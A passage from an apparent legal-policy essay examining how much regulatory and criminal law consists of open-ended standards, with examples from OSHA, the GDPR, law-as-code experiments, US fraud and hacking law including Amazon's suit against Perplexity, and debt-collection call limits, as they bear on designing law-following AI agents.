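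Accident rates help even less with the gym's invoices, because nobody records how often office managers keep goods they haven't paid for. A court would probably have to imagine an honest and competent office manager and ask what that person would have done. But a manager with forty invoices to check might excusably miss the supplier's mistake, while an agent can compare every line with the delivery note with little effort. If the legal test is what the agent should have noticed, a court may reasonably expect it to notice more than a manager would.

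## How much regulatory law consists of standards

Regulation, the law that governs how businesses and other organisations carry on particular activities, contains too many vague provisions for the designers of a law-following agent to leave them out. But nobody has a sound figure for their overall share. The share depends on whether one counts provisions, words, decisions, enforcement actions or the harm at stake, and these measures can produce very different figures for the same body of law.

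### Thousands of requirements and one general duty

American workplace safety law contains both rules and standards. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces thousands of detailed requirements. On a building site, for example, employers must generally protect workers from falls of six feet or more, and the top rail of a guardrail must be 42 inches high, plus or minus three inches. OSHA calls these requirements "standards", although a lawyer would classify most of them as rules.

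The Act also contains a general duty clause, which in about 35 words requires employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA uses it mainly for hazards that no specific requirement covers. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in Florida in 2010, OSHA cited SeaWorld under this clause because it had no requirement about whales. A federal appeals court upheld the citation in 2014 by two votes to one. The majority said SeaWorld's own safety training showed that it recognised the hazard. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, compared close contact with whales to tackling in American football, a danger that is part of the activity. The judges largely agreed about the harm whales can do, but disagreed about how much danger an employer may build into a job.

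Suppose a roofing company has an AI agent plan its jobs for one summer. The company is subject to 499 specific requirements and the general duty. None of the specific requirements covers heat, so the agent has to decide under the general duty when it is too hot to send a crew onto a roof. The figures in this example are invented.

| What one counts | Total | Under the general duty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
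| Provisions that apply to the company | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Decisions the agent makes | 2,000 | 200 | 10% |
| Citations from inspectors | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Workers seriously hurt if the agent ignored the law | 8 | 4 | 50% |

The number of provisions matters to somebody translating the law into code, because they have to deal with each provision once. The number of decisions measures how often the agent has to exercise judgment. But designers deciding whether to leave out the general duty should rely mostly on the last row, because leaving out the duty would remove only one provision in 500 but half of the protection.

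The count of provisions is also too low, because some of the specific requirements contain standards. Under OSHA's first-aid requirement, a workplace with no clinic or hospital "in near proximity" must have a trained person and "adequate" supplies. Someone has to decide whether a hospital twelve minutes away is near enough for a crew working with saws.

Enforcement actions are probably the worst guide to how much regulatory law consists of standards. Fall protection has topped OSHA's annual list of most-cited requirements for more than a decade, partly because falls are common and partly because an inspector can see a missing guardrail. To prove a breach of the general duty, OSHA has to show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the employer could feasibly have reduced it. A low number of general-duty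 citations may therefore mean only that breaches are hard to prove.

European privacy law has the same problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell people, in accessible language, what they do with personal data. Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato (2024), in *Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, note that a regulator can easily check whether a privacy policy contains the required information, whereas readability is subjective and hard to enforce. In a later study of German firms, *Effective Regulation and Firm Compliance*, Gambato, Ganglmair and Krämer (2026) found that the GDPR made privacy policies less readable on average. A company that responds only to enforcement might safely neglect the duty to be readable, but a law-following agent that writes privacy policies would still have to meet it, because the duty is law even when nobody enforces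 it.

### Counting open-textured terms

The simplest way to measure standards would be to search statutes and regulations for words like "reasonable". The RegData project at George Mason University's Mercatus Center has instead counted restrictive terms such as "shall" and "must", and found more than a million in US federal regulations. But that count doesn't distinguish a rule requiring a 42-inch guardrail from a standard requiring adequate supplies, so it measures the quantity of regulation and not the share that consists of standards.

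The most careful measurement of open-textured terms, in *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024), covers four European laws: the GDPR, a parallel directive on data held by police, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. The researchers wanted to know how much of each law would be hard to turn into software. Twenty law students worked in ten pairs, and each student read about 5,000 words and listed every open-textured term. They asked whether a word could refer to more than one quantity, had a broad range of meanings, lacked an agreed definition or was value-laden. Each student then reviewed the terms that only their partner had listed and decided whether to add them.

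Guitton and colleagues found that average agreement between the students, measured with Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.24 when they worked alone to 0.70 after they had reviewed each other's terms. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Some of the rise may be due to deference, because accepting a partner's suggestion takes less effort than rejecting it. To check for arbitrary agreement, Guitton and colleagues compared the reasons students gave in the two rounds and found that the mix had hardly changed. This is some evidence against careless agreement, but a student who deferred to a partner could still have picked a sensible reason afterwards.

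The researchers then flagged every clause that contained a listed term. Two other students and two of the researchers had compiled an earlier list, and the result for the GDPR depends a good deal on the choice of list.

| Terms that count as open-textured | GDPR clauses containing one |
|---|---|
| Those both students in a pair listed independently | 48% |
| Those on the earlier list by four people | 61% |
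| Those both students accepted after review | 65% |
| Those any student listed | 74.8% |

With the reviewed list, the figures for the other laws were 54% for the Convention, 68% for the police directive and 74% for the Charter. None of these figures represents regulation in general, because Guitton and colleagues deliberately chose laws they expected to contain many open-textured words.

These percentages also cover more than standards, because Guitton and colleagues use "open-texture" for almost anything that would trouble a programmer, including ambiguity and vagueness. Their instructions gave "month" as an example, because a month can have 28, 29, 30 or 31 days. Very few people would say that an agent needs values of its own to apply a deadline of one month. In the second round, the question about value-laden words accounted for only 16% of the reasons students gave. That figure underestimates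 the share of evaluative terms, though, because the instructions used "appropriate behaviours" to illustrate a broad spectrum of meanings, and deciding what is appropriate usually takes evaluation.

Searching for "reasonable" would not work well, because only nine of the 465 entries on the reviewed list contain "reasonable" or "reasonably". More than a dozen contain "appropriate", and others, such as "undue delay" and "disproportionate effort", use neither word but require much the same kind of judgment.

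Counting whole clauses can also misstate how much judgment the law requires. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that discovers a data breach must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The clause counts as open-textured, but its 72-hour limit settles many cases. An agent that reports every breach within an hour would hardly ever have to decide what "undue" means. Some clauses without open-textured terms, such as the one setting a five-year term for the chair of the European Data Protection Board, don't require companies to decide anything. Leaving those out would probably raise the share of clauses that require judgment from the companies the GDPR regulates.

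The students also looked only at the text of each law, not at court decisions and official guidance, which may have settled the meaning of some of the terms they listed. Guitton and colleagues suggest that a real project would need specialists who know that material. Extending the count to thousands of regulations would take too many specialists, so *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to find the terms instead. A model could read more law than twenty students, but somebody would still have to choose among the counting methods that gave 48% and 74.8% for the same regulation.

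### Why some areas are more determinate than others

Even a good average might not be very useful. In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), the law professor Harry Surden argued that legal provisions differ in determinacy, or how far the law and the facts fix a single answer. He considered it too general to ask whether computers can apply "the law", because some areas are determinate enough for computers to handle routine cases and others are not. Lawyers may underestimate the determinate areas because they spend their time on disputes, and people seldom dispute a case with an obvious answer.

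Income tax is the usual example of a determinate area of law. American tax software turns the tax code into a series of questions, and Pasquale accepts that it works very well for simple returns. He cites the tax expert William Gale, who thinks the government could easily calculate the tax of people who take the standard deduction. But Pasquale expects most efforts to rewrite legal rules as code to fail, and he thinks software often falters on more complicated legal questions.

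Determinacy also varies within tax law. An employee with one salary and no unusual deductions may need only arithmetic to work out her tax. The owner of a small company can deduct business expenses that are "ordinary and necessary", including a "reasonable" salary for work actually done. If she pays her son $90,000 a year to run the company's social media accounts, the tax office may well ask whether that is reasonable. Rules may be enough to settle most income tax returns, but standards probably matter for a larger share of the money in dispute, since people with complicated affairs tend to have more at stake.

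Surden's argument suggests that a law-following agent could start in areas where the law is determinate. But it gives less support to designers who want to include only determinate subjects, because the same agent may prepare an employee's tax return and then a business owner's, which raises less determinate questions within the same subject.

### What programmers leave to the user

People who translate a law into computer code have to deal with every condition in it, so their work shows which parts still require judgment. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which expressed part of the 1981 Act as if-then rules. For example, a person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if one parent was a citizen or was settled there at the time of the birth. Given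 the facts, the program could work out whether someone was a citizen and explain how it had reached the answer.

The program could not work out whether someone was of good character, had a reasonable excuse or had sufficient knowledge of English, so it left those questions to the user. It could still conclude that a person qualified provided that the person was of good character, which is useful because it shows exactly which question remains. But an AI agent acting without a lawyer has to answer such questions itself.

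The number of open-ended terms in a statute is a poor guide to how much judgment it requires, as the Act's conditions for naturalisation show. An applicant on the standard route must normally have lived in the country for five years and been absent for no more than 450 days in that time, and a computer can add up the days. The open-ended requirement of good character is one condition among several, but it applies to every such applicant and may decide the case for someone with an old conviction for theft.

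Even a numerical limit can leave programmers with choices. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues asked 52 programmers to automate a speed limit, each working separately on data from the same hour-long commute. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the number of tickets their programs issued ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the programmers were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point. Some had to implement the letter of the law, while others received a written specification that a lawyer and a computer scientist had checked.

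Suppose a sensor records a car's speed once a second, and the driver exceeds the limit by up to five miles per hour in three stretches lasting ten minutes altogether. A program that counts each reading over the limit as an offence issues 600 tickets. One that counts each stretch as an offence issues three, and one that ignores speeds up to ten miles per hour over the limit issues none. All three programs use the same speed readings and the same limit.

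The programmers in the experiment were deciding how to punish speeding, so the experiment is too narrow to support the conclusion, sometimes drawn from it, that speed limits are not really rules. An agent that only has to obey the limit can stay below it and never needs to know whether ten minutes of speeding is one offence or 600. It still needs a small margin, because the test car exceeded the limit on hills even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

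Lawmakers may not have wanted exact obedience. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote many laws on the unstated assumption that officials would be lenient, and note that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. If a legislature set a speed limit of 65 because it expected police to ignore drivers doing 70, a machine that enforces 65 exactly applies a stricter law than the legislature intended. Exact obedience by an agent seems less troubling than exact enforcement, because arriving a few minutes late is much less serious than being fined.

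### When coders disagree

Lawyers who encode the same law also make different choices from one another. In *Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023), three legally trained research assistants separately encoded parts of the Australian Copyright Act. They first defined basic statements that could be true or false, such as "is a person", and then combined them into if-then rules. In the first week, any two coders shared on average only 4.27% of their basic statements and none of their rules. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then separately encoded other sections of the Act. This time they shared 57.64% of their statements but only 1.01% of their rules.

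Those numbers exaggerate the disagreement about what the Act means. One coder coded the passage on the purpose of research or study as a single statement, while another split it into eight. "If A or B, then C" can also be coded as one rule or two. When Witt and colleagues tidied the names and some of the structure, the agreement figures rose considerably.

| | Shared statements | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
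| Week 1, as written | 4.27% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Week 2, as written | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 84.86% | 38.72% |

The experiment used three coders and different sections each week, so it can't show how much disagreement to expect elsewhere. It also can't show how much of the remaining gap reflects differences in meaning, since two rules written differently may have the same effect. But Witt and colleagues did find legal difficulties in the encodings, including vague terms, ambiguous sentence structure and facts that nobody could know in advance.

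Even if the coders had agreed, the standards would have remained. The sections from the first week allow "fair dealing" with a copyrighted work for purposes such as study, criticism and news reporting. Three coders could all write that a student may copy a work if the dealing is fair and its purpose is study, but each program would still need somebody to decide whether copying forty pages was fair. Under the project's conventions, coders marked statements that needed human interpretation with an asterisk.

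Mistakes in the apparently mechanical parts can be very expensive. Witt and colleagues describe Australia's "robodebt" system, which compared government records to find people who had received too much in welfare payments. Legal errors in the system produced hundreds of thousands of false debts and led to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The system spread people's annual income evenly over the year, although entitlement depended on what they earned in each fortnight. A casual worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while she was claiming. The arithmetic was correct and no evaluative word was involved, but averaging was the wrong calculation to use.

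### Formally verified law

Language models now make it much cheaper to translate law into code. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) uses them to translate legal texts into the same family of logic that Witt's coders used. Heydari and Leowald propose a more ambitious system, in which a language model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language and a separate program checks the translation. If the check fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

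Their language extends Catala, a programming language designed for statutes that state a general rule followed by exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses it. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, which a person has to resolve. Catala has helped find an error in the software that calculates family benefits in France.

Heydari and Leowald's checker offers different guarantees for different parts of the law. For deadlines, taxes and similar calculations, it can prove that a result follows from the formal rules. For open-textured questions, such as whether a restriction on someone's rights is proportionate, it can confirm that an argument covers every required step and that the steps connect logically. An argument that leaves out one of the affected rights would fail. But two arguments that discuss the same rights and reach opposite conclusions could both pass,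 because the checker does not determine how much each right should count.

The stronger guarantee is also limited, because it covers only what follows from the formal rules, and those rules may misstate the statute. Heydari and Leowald cite an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. A computer can read syntactically valid code, but the code may still calculate the wrong tax. The checker also tests for gaps, conflicts and violations of other constraints, but it would presumably have accepted robodebt's averaging unless someone had thought to add a constraint against it.

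*Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) describes a procedure for determining whether a particular use of personal data is lawful. The procedure settles open-textured terms case by case, and its designers accept that their interpretation of the GDPR may be incorrect or incomplete.

Heydari and Leowald assume that a "meaningful portion" of law leaves no room for competing interpretations. That is plausible, and tax software is good evidence for it, but they do not measure the portion. It can't be inferred from Guitton's figures either, because a clause may settle most cases even if it contains an open-textured word, and some clauses without one may matter to almost nobody.

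For the developer of a particular agent, a narrower count would be more useful. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a provider's first compliance task is to list everything its agent does to the outside world, along with the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They show how the applicable law changes with the agent's actions. For example, a customer service agent that processes refunds triggers fewer obligations than a recruitment agent that ranks job applicants. The developer could have lawyers mark each listed action whose legality depends on a standard, then weight the actions by how often they occur and how much harm a mistake would do. The weighted share that depends on standards might be close to zero for an agent that files tax returns for employees with one salary. It would be close to 100% for the shoe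 shop's refund agent, because almost every claim it decides depends on whether the shoes were of satisfactory quality.

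## How much criminal law consists of standards

Criminal law contains many standards, some of them in its most serious offences, even though there is more reason to expect rules there than in regulation. Most legal systems accept that the state may punish people only for conduct that was already a crime. The standards may cause an AI agent less difficulty than one would expect from their number, because much of what its designers most want it to refuse, such as murder, extortion and stealing passwords, is criminal however a court applies those standards.

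### Defining crimes in advance

The principle of legality requires the law to define crimes in advance. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights contains this principle, and the US Supreme Court held in 1812 that federal judges cannot create crimes.

American courts also strike down criminal laws that are too vague, because such laws don't give people fair notice of what is illegal and let police and prosecutors choose offenders as they please. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and behave in a way "annoying to persons passing by". Different things annoy different people, so people could not tell whether they were breaking the law.

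*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a minimum sentence of 15 years for people caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause counted a crime as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Under the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime, and estimate how dangerous that was. It is hard to say whether the ordinary burglar breaks into an empty house or meets the owner. The court struck down the clause, and Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that the court had tried repeatedly to make sense of it and failed. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the court struck down a similar clause in a deportation case by five votes to four.

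These decisions leave most standards alone. Scalia wrote that the court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase like "substantial risk" to actual conduct, and he quoted Holmes's remark in *Nash* about estimating a matter of degree. The Montana justices, however, struck down the "reasonable and prudent" speed law.

Courts also apply a rule of lenity, under which they resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The Supreme Court usually applies it only when serious ambiguity remains after every other method of interpretation. Lenity also works less well for words like "reasonable" than for words like "vehicle". A court unsure whether "vehicle" includes an aeroplane can choose the narrower meaning, but "reasonable" has no obvious narrower meaning.

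### Standards in offences and defences

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many American states have drawn on, builds standards into its definitions of fault. People are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, and negligent if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. In both cases their conduct must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have acted.

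No fixed percentage makes a risk substantial and unjustifiable. A surgeon may be right to attempt an operation that kills half the patients if all of them would die without it. Someone who points a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a friend and pulls the trigger as a joke is reckless, though the risk is only one in six.

Under the Code, recklessness is also the minimum fault for most offences whose definitions don't mention a mental state, so a single definition brings a standard into offences throughout a criminal code. That sounds worse for an agent than it is. Somebody who breaks a window on purpose also meets the requirement, and a court then has no need to measure any deviation. The word "gross" helps too. An agent that takes the reasonable care civil law demands cannot have deviated grossly from it, so it can avoid these offences without knowing exactly where criminal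 fault begins. (Other offences require intent or knowledge, and legal scholars, including O'Keefe and colleagues, have discussed how the law might attribute mental states to AI agents.)

Defences contain standards as well. In England, a person may use force in self-defence that is reasonable in the circumstances as they believe them to be. In a 1921 American self-defence case, Holmes wrote that "detached reflection cannot be demanded in the presence of an uplifted knife". An AI agent that works through a computer will seldom use force. The nearest equivalent is probably breaking into an attacker's computer to stop an attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, has no general exception for victims who do that.

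The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a felony to join a contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the Act covered only unreasonable restraints. Two years later, in *Nash*, it rejected the argument that this made the crime too vague. Courts have since turned part of the standard into rules. They treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or rig bids as illegal without asking whether they were reasonable, and the Justice Department brings most of its criminal antitrust cases against such agreements. An agent that sets prices for a hotel therefore must not agree on rates with the hotel across the road, but it is much less clear when two agents that use the same pricing software and never contact each other have agreed to anything.

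American fraud law has widened and narrowed several times. In 1988 Congress extended it to schemes that deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services", without defining those services. Prosecutors used the provision against Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, who had misled shareholders about the company's finances. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved the provision from vagueness by confining it to bribes and kickbacks, which Skilling had not taken. Justice Scalia and two other justices thought the majority had written a new crime and should have struck the provision down.

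In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld fraud convictions over two painting projects in Philadelphia. A contractor had won the projects by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, which in fact only passed paperwork along for a fee. The state got the painting it had paid for, but the court held that lying to obtain money can be fraud even if the liar does not mean to leave the victim poorer. The lie must still be material, which roughly means that it matters to the other side's decision, though the court did not settle the exact test. An agent that invents a charity to get a designer's charity discount has surely told a material lie. Falsely telling her that its client has always loved her work probably isn't material, though she may have taken the job partly because of it.

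English theft and fraud offences depend on dishonesty. The leading case is a civil one, *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million at a London casino. He had pretended to be superstitious to get the croupier to turn certain cards around, and could later recognise them by tiny differences in the pattern on their backs. He sincerely believed this was fair play. The UK Supreme Court held that it was cheating, and restated the test for dishonesty. A jury should first establish what the defendant knew or believed about the facts, then decide whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Under the previous test, defendants were dishonest only if they also realised that ordinary people would consider their conduct dishonest. The Court of Appeal confirmed in 2020 that the new test applies in criminal trials.

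The change makes the dishonesty test somewhat easier to apply to an agent, because nobody has to ask whether the agent recognised its conduct as dishonest. The agent still has to know what ordinary decent people think, which may differ from what most people do, as with fair dealing.

### Kahan on delegation

The law professor Dan Kahan argued in *Lenity and Federal Common Law Crimes* (1994) that the ban on judge-made federal crimes is mostly a fiction. Congress prohibits "any scheme or artifice to defraud", and judges decide case by case what that covers. Kahan saw this as delegated lawmaking and thought it had advantages. Legislators save the time of describing every kind of fraud, and swindlers cannot easily design a scheme that falls just outside the text. On his account, courts apply lenity so rarely because strict lenity would force Congress to define the crimes in detail itself.

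In a 1996 article, Kahan proposed giving the Justice Department, rather than the courts, the leading role in interpreting federal criminal statutes. Courts would defer to its published readings, as they then deferred to other agencies' readings of civil statutes. He expected this to restrain federal prosecutors in local offices who stretch a statute to win a particular case.

One objection is that the first defendant in a new line of cases learns what the law is at trial. Kahan's answer was that people who work at the edge of fraud generally know they are doing something wrong. This is fairly convincing for a man who invents a charity, but much less so for someone who asks an AI browser to buy batteries. Another objection, which William Stuntz made in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law* (2001), is that broad criminal statutes give power mainly to prosecutors. Most defendants plead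 guilty, so judges never get to decide many of the questions that Congress supposedly left to them.

The Supreme Court has not followed Kahan's recommendations. It said in 2014 that courts owe no deference to the government's reading of a criminal statute, and in 2024 it ended deference to agencies' readings of civil statutes too. His description has proved more accurate, since judges created the limit to bribes and kickbacks in *Skilling*. That description also affects the argument from legitimacy, because where Congress has left the courts to define a crime, an agent that predicts their decisions is at least relying on a body with authority to make them.

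### The core of an offence and its edge

The core of homicide is killing someone intentionally without a legal excuse. An agent with only a computer could do it by hiring a killer or by changing a patient's prescription to a lethal dose. It wouldn't need to understand recklessness or reasonable force to know that either act is a crime.

Gross negligence manslaughter is an extreme example of a crime defined by a standard. In *R v Adomako* (1994), an English anaesthetist had failed for several minutes to notice that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose. The House of Lords held that a jury must decide whether negligence that caused a death was bad enough to be criminal, and Lord Mackay admitted that the test was somewhat circular. Ten years later, the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that this circularity made the offence too uncertain under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human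 Rights. Suppose a hospital's AI agent silences an alarm because the previous 300 were false, and the patient dies. No statute sets the number of false alarms that would excuse a human technician who did the same.

Fraud has more borderline cases, because honest business involves much concealment. In 2016 a federal appeals court reversed the fraud conviction of David Weimert, a banker who had misled the parties to a property deal about one another's negotiating positions. The court reasoned that buyers and sellers often hide what they would accept, and that Congress had not made this a crime.

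| Offence | Acts in the core | Acts near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Hiring a killer; changing a prescription to a lethal dose | Silencing a hospital alarm that is usually false |
| Fraud | Billing for goods nobody ordered; copying a bank's website to collect passwords | Bluffing about a client's other offers; leaving a known defect out of a sales listing |
| Price fixing | Agreeing on room rates with a rival hotel | Taking prices from software that also advises the rival |
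| Unlawful computer access | Logging in with a stolen password | Shopping on a website for a customer after the site's owner has objected |

Acts in the core generally do much more harm, but a commercial agent will face cases at the edge more often. A purchasing agent may never have an opportunity to poison anyone, but it may have to decide several times a day how far it can bluff. A developer can train it to refuse the acts in the core without settling the cases at the edge, which gives the proposal's defenders part of a reply to the objection that the law is open-ended.

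### Access without authorization

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization", or to exceed authorized access, and thereby obtain information. Victims can also sue under the Act, so civil suits help determine what the crime covers. A victim who sues must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026).

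The doubts about "access" and "authorization" come from open texture, because Congress chose those words before there were online shops or software that could use such shops. Neither word requires anyone to judge what is fair.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his authorized access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that a person exceeds authorized access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, such as restricted files, and not by using permitted information for a bad purpose. On the government's reading, an employee who read the news on an office computer against company policy might have been a criminal. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can put something off limits,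 or whether a contract or written policy can too.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had already decided a case much closer to what AI agents do. Power Ventures ran a service that logged in to Facebook for people who had willingly shared their passwords. In 2016 the court held that Facebook could still block the company, and that continuing to access the site after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorized access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this reasoning to AI agents before Amazon's suit against Perplexity. In a 2022 case involving the company hiQ, the same court held that copying publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access without authorization. But hiQ later lost on a claim that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

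Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Ropes & Gray report that before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to add the label that would have let Amazon recognize the Assistant and block it.

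Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order, in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit paused the order about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court set the order aside on 4 August.

The judges reasoned that the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and that "whoever" means a person. They wrote that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges also relied on lenity, because Amazon's theory might have made ordinary users of such agents criminals. The judges limited the ruling to this law and these facts, and left open whether Perplexity might be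 liable in tort.

The ruling is of limited use to a law-following agent. The judges decided who was accessing Amazon, so they did not have to decide whether the Assistant's shopping was authorized. O'Keefe and colleagues want to place duties directly on agents, and they worry about acts that would be illegal if a human did them. Suppose a human assistant logs in with a customer's password after Amazon has told him to stay out. *Power Ventures* suggests that he is breaking the law, and the Ninth Circuit distinguished that decision without overruling it. An agent held to the same duties as a human might therefore have to stay out of Amazon, even though Perplexity may, for now, let it in.

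The result may also depend on engineering that the customer never sees. Ropes & Gray warn that an agent might be treated differently if it contacts a website from its developer's own servers. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman thinks that a developer that helps its users enough could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the one legally responsible. He also asks how the ruling affects users, since the court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate them through its terms of service.

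Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had refused to apply an earlier decision of the same court (MLex, 2026) and that website owners need to be able to keep out potentially destructive agents. The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter because the August ruling depended on the evidence then available about which computers contacted Amazon. The ruling concerned only the temporary order, so there was no final judgment on the hacking claim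 when the case returned to the district court.

Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before it filed the complaint, and showing users a notice that unauthorized agents violate the store's conditions of use. If Amazon's contract argument succeeds, an agent built to obey only criminal law could keep shopping there, but one built to honor its customer's contracts as well would have to stop.

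## How precedent, guidance and safe harbors make standards more specific

Suppose a collection company has an AI agent telephone a woman who owes $1,200 on a credit card. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977, which mainly covers companies that collect debts for others, prohibits harassment, including making someone's telephone ring repeatedly with intent to annoy, abuse or harass. The Act sets no number of calls, so for more than forty years collectors had to estimate one from court decisions. Since November 2021, a federal regulation has set a limit of seven calls in seven days. The agent can easily keep to that limit, but it settles less of the law on harassment than it seems to.

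### How courts turn standards into rules

A court applying a standard usually gives reasons, and later courts compare new cases with the old ones. If the same kind of conduct keeps failing the test, a higher court may announce that it is always illegal, so nobody has to argue in later cases about whether it was reasonable. Schauer called this "rulification" in a 2005 article. He thought judges and officials tend to make rules for themselves even when lawmakers deliberately left them free, because deciding every case from scratch is a burden.

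The outright ban on price fixing developed in this way. Courts normally judge a restraint of trade by examining the market and the agreement's likely effects. In 1927 makers of bathroom fixtures argued that the prices they had fixed were reasonable, and the Supreme Court refused to consider the argument. A reasonable price may later become unreasonable, so a court that accepted the defence would have had to keep checking the prices. In 1972 the Court explained that it condemns a type of agreement outright only after "considerable experience" with it, which is close to the condition Cardozo set for rules about railway crossings.

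Courts can also turn such a rule back into a standard. In 1911 the Supreme Court prohibited agreements between manufacturers and shops that set minimum resale prices. In 2007 it overruled that decision by five votes to four and told courts to judge these agreements by their effects. An agent that relied on the older cases would refuse many agreements that federal law now permits.

Courts never settled on a number of calls at which a debt collector's calling becomes harassment. In 2004 a federal court in Maryland left it to a jury to decide whether 26 to 28 calls in about two months amounted to harassment. In 2010 a court in Florida dismissed a claim about 57 calls, seven of them on one day, and in 2011 a court in Kansas dismissed one about 149 calls in two months. These decisions may be consistent, because the judges also considered the pattern of the calls and whether anyone had asked the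 collector to stop. An agent could learn from them which facts matter, but not how many calls it could safely make. More litigation might not have helped much, since most claims settle and a jury's verdict creates no precedent.

### Seven calls in seven days

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, supplied the number in Regulation F. The regulation's *§ 1006.14 Harassing, oppressive, or abusive conduct* creates two rebuttable presumptions, which are conclusions the law draws unless somebody proves otherwise. A collector is presumed to comply with the ban on repeated calls if it calls a person about a particular debt no more than seven times within seven consecutive days and does not call again within seven days of talking to the person about that debt. A collector that breaks either condition is presumed to violate the ban.

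The agent can compute most of this from its call log. It counts the calls it has placed about the credit card debt during the past seven days, including calls that rang without an answer but not busy signals or calls to the woman's lawyer. It also leaves out calls she agreed to receive during the previous week, so it has to recognise that "call back on Monday" is consent. Recognising this takes some understanding of English, but the agent doesn't have to judge what is fair. If it talked to her on Friday 14 August, that Friday counts as the first day, so it can call again on Friday 21 August.

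The limit applies to each debt separately. If the woman also owes money on a second card and a medical bill, the company can place 21 unanswered calls in a week and still have the presumption in its favor. But three student loans serviced under one account number count as a single debt.

Either side can rebut a presumption. The commentary lists facts that may be enough to do so, and the last column of this table includes some of them.

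| What the agent does | Presumption about the calls | What might rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls once a day for a week without an answer | Complies | The woman has already told the company that she doesn't owe the debt |
| Calls once on Wednesday and six times on Friday | Complies | Six of the calls came on one day |
| Places 21 unanswered calls in a week, seven for each of three debts | Complies | The pattern of all the calls to her |
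| Calls eight times in a week about one debt | Violates | The law required the last call |
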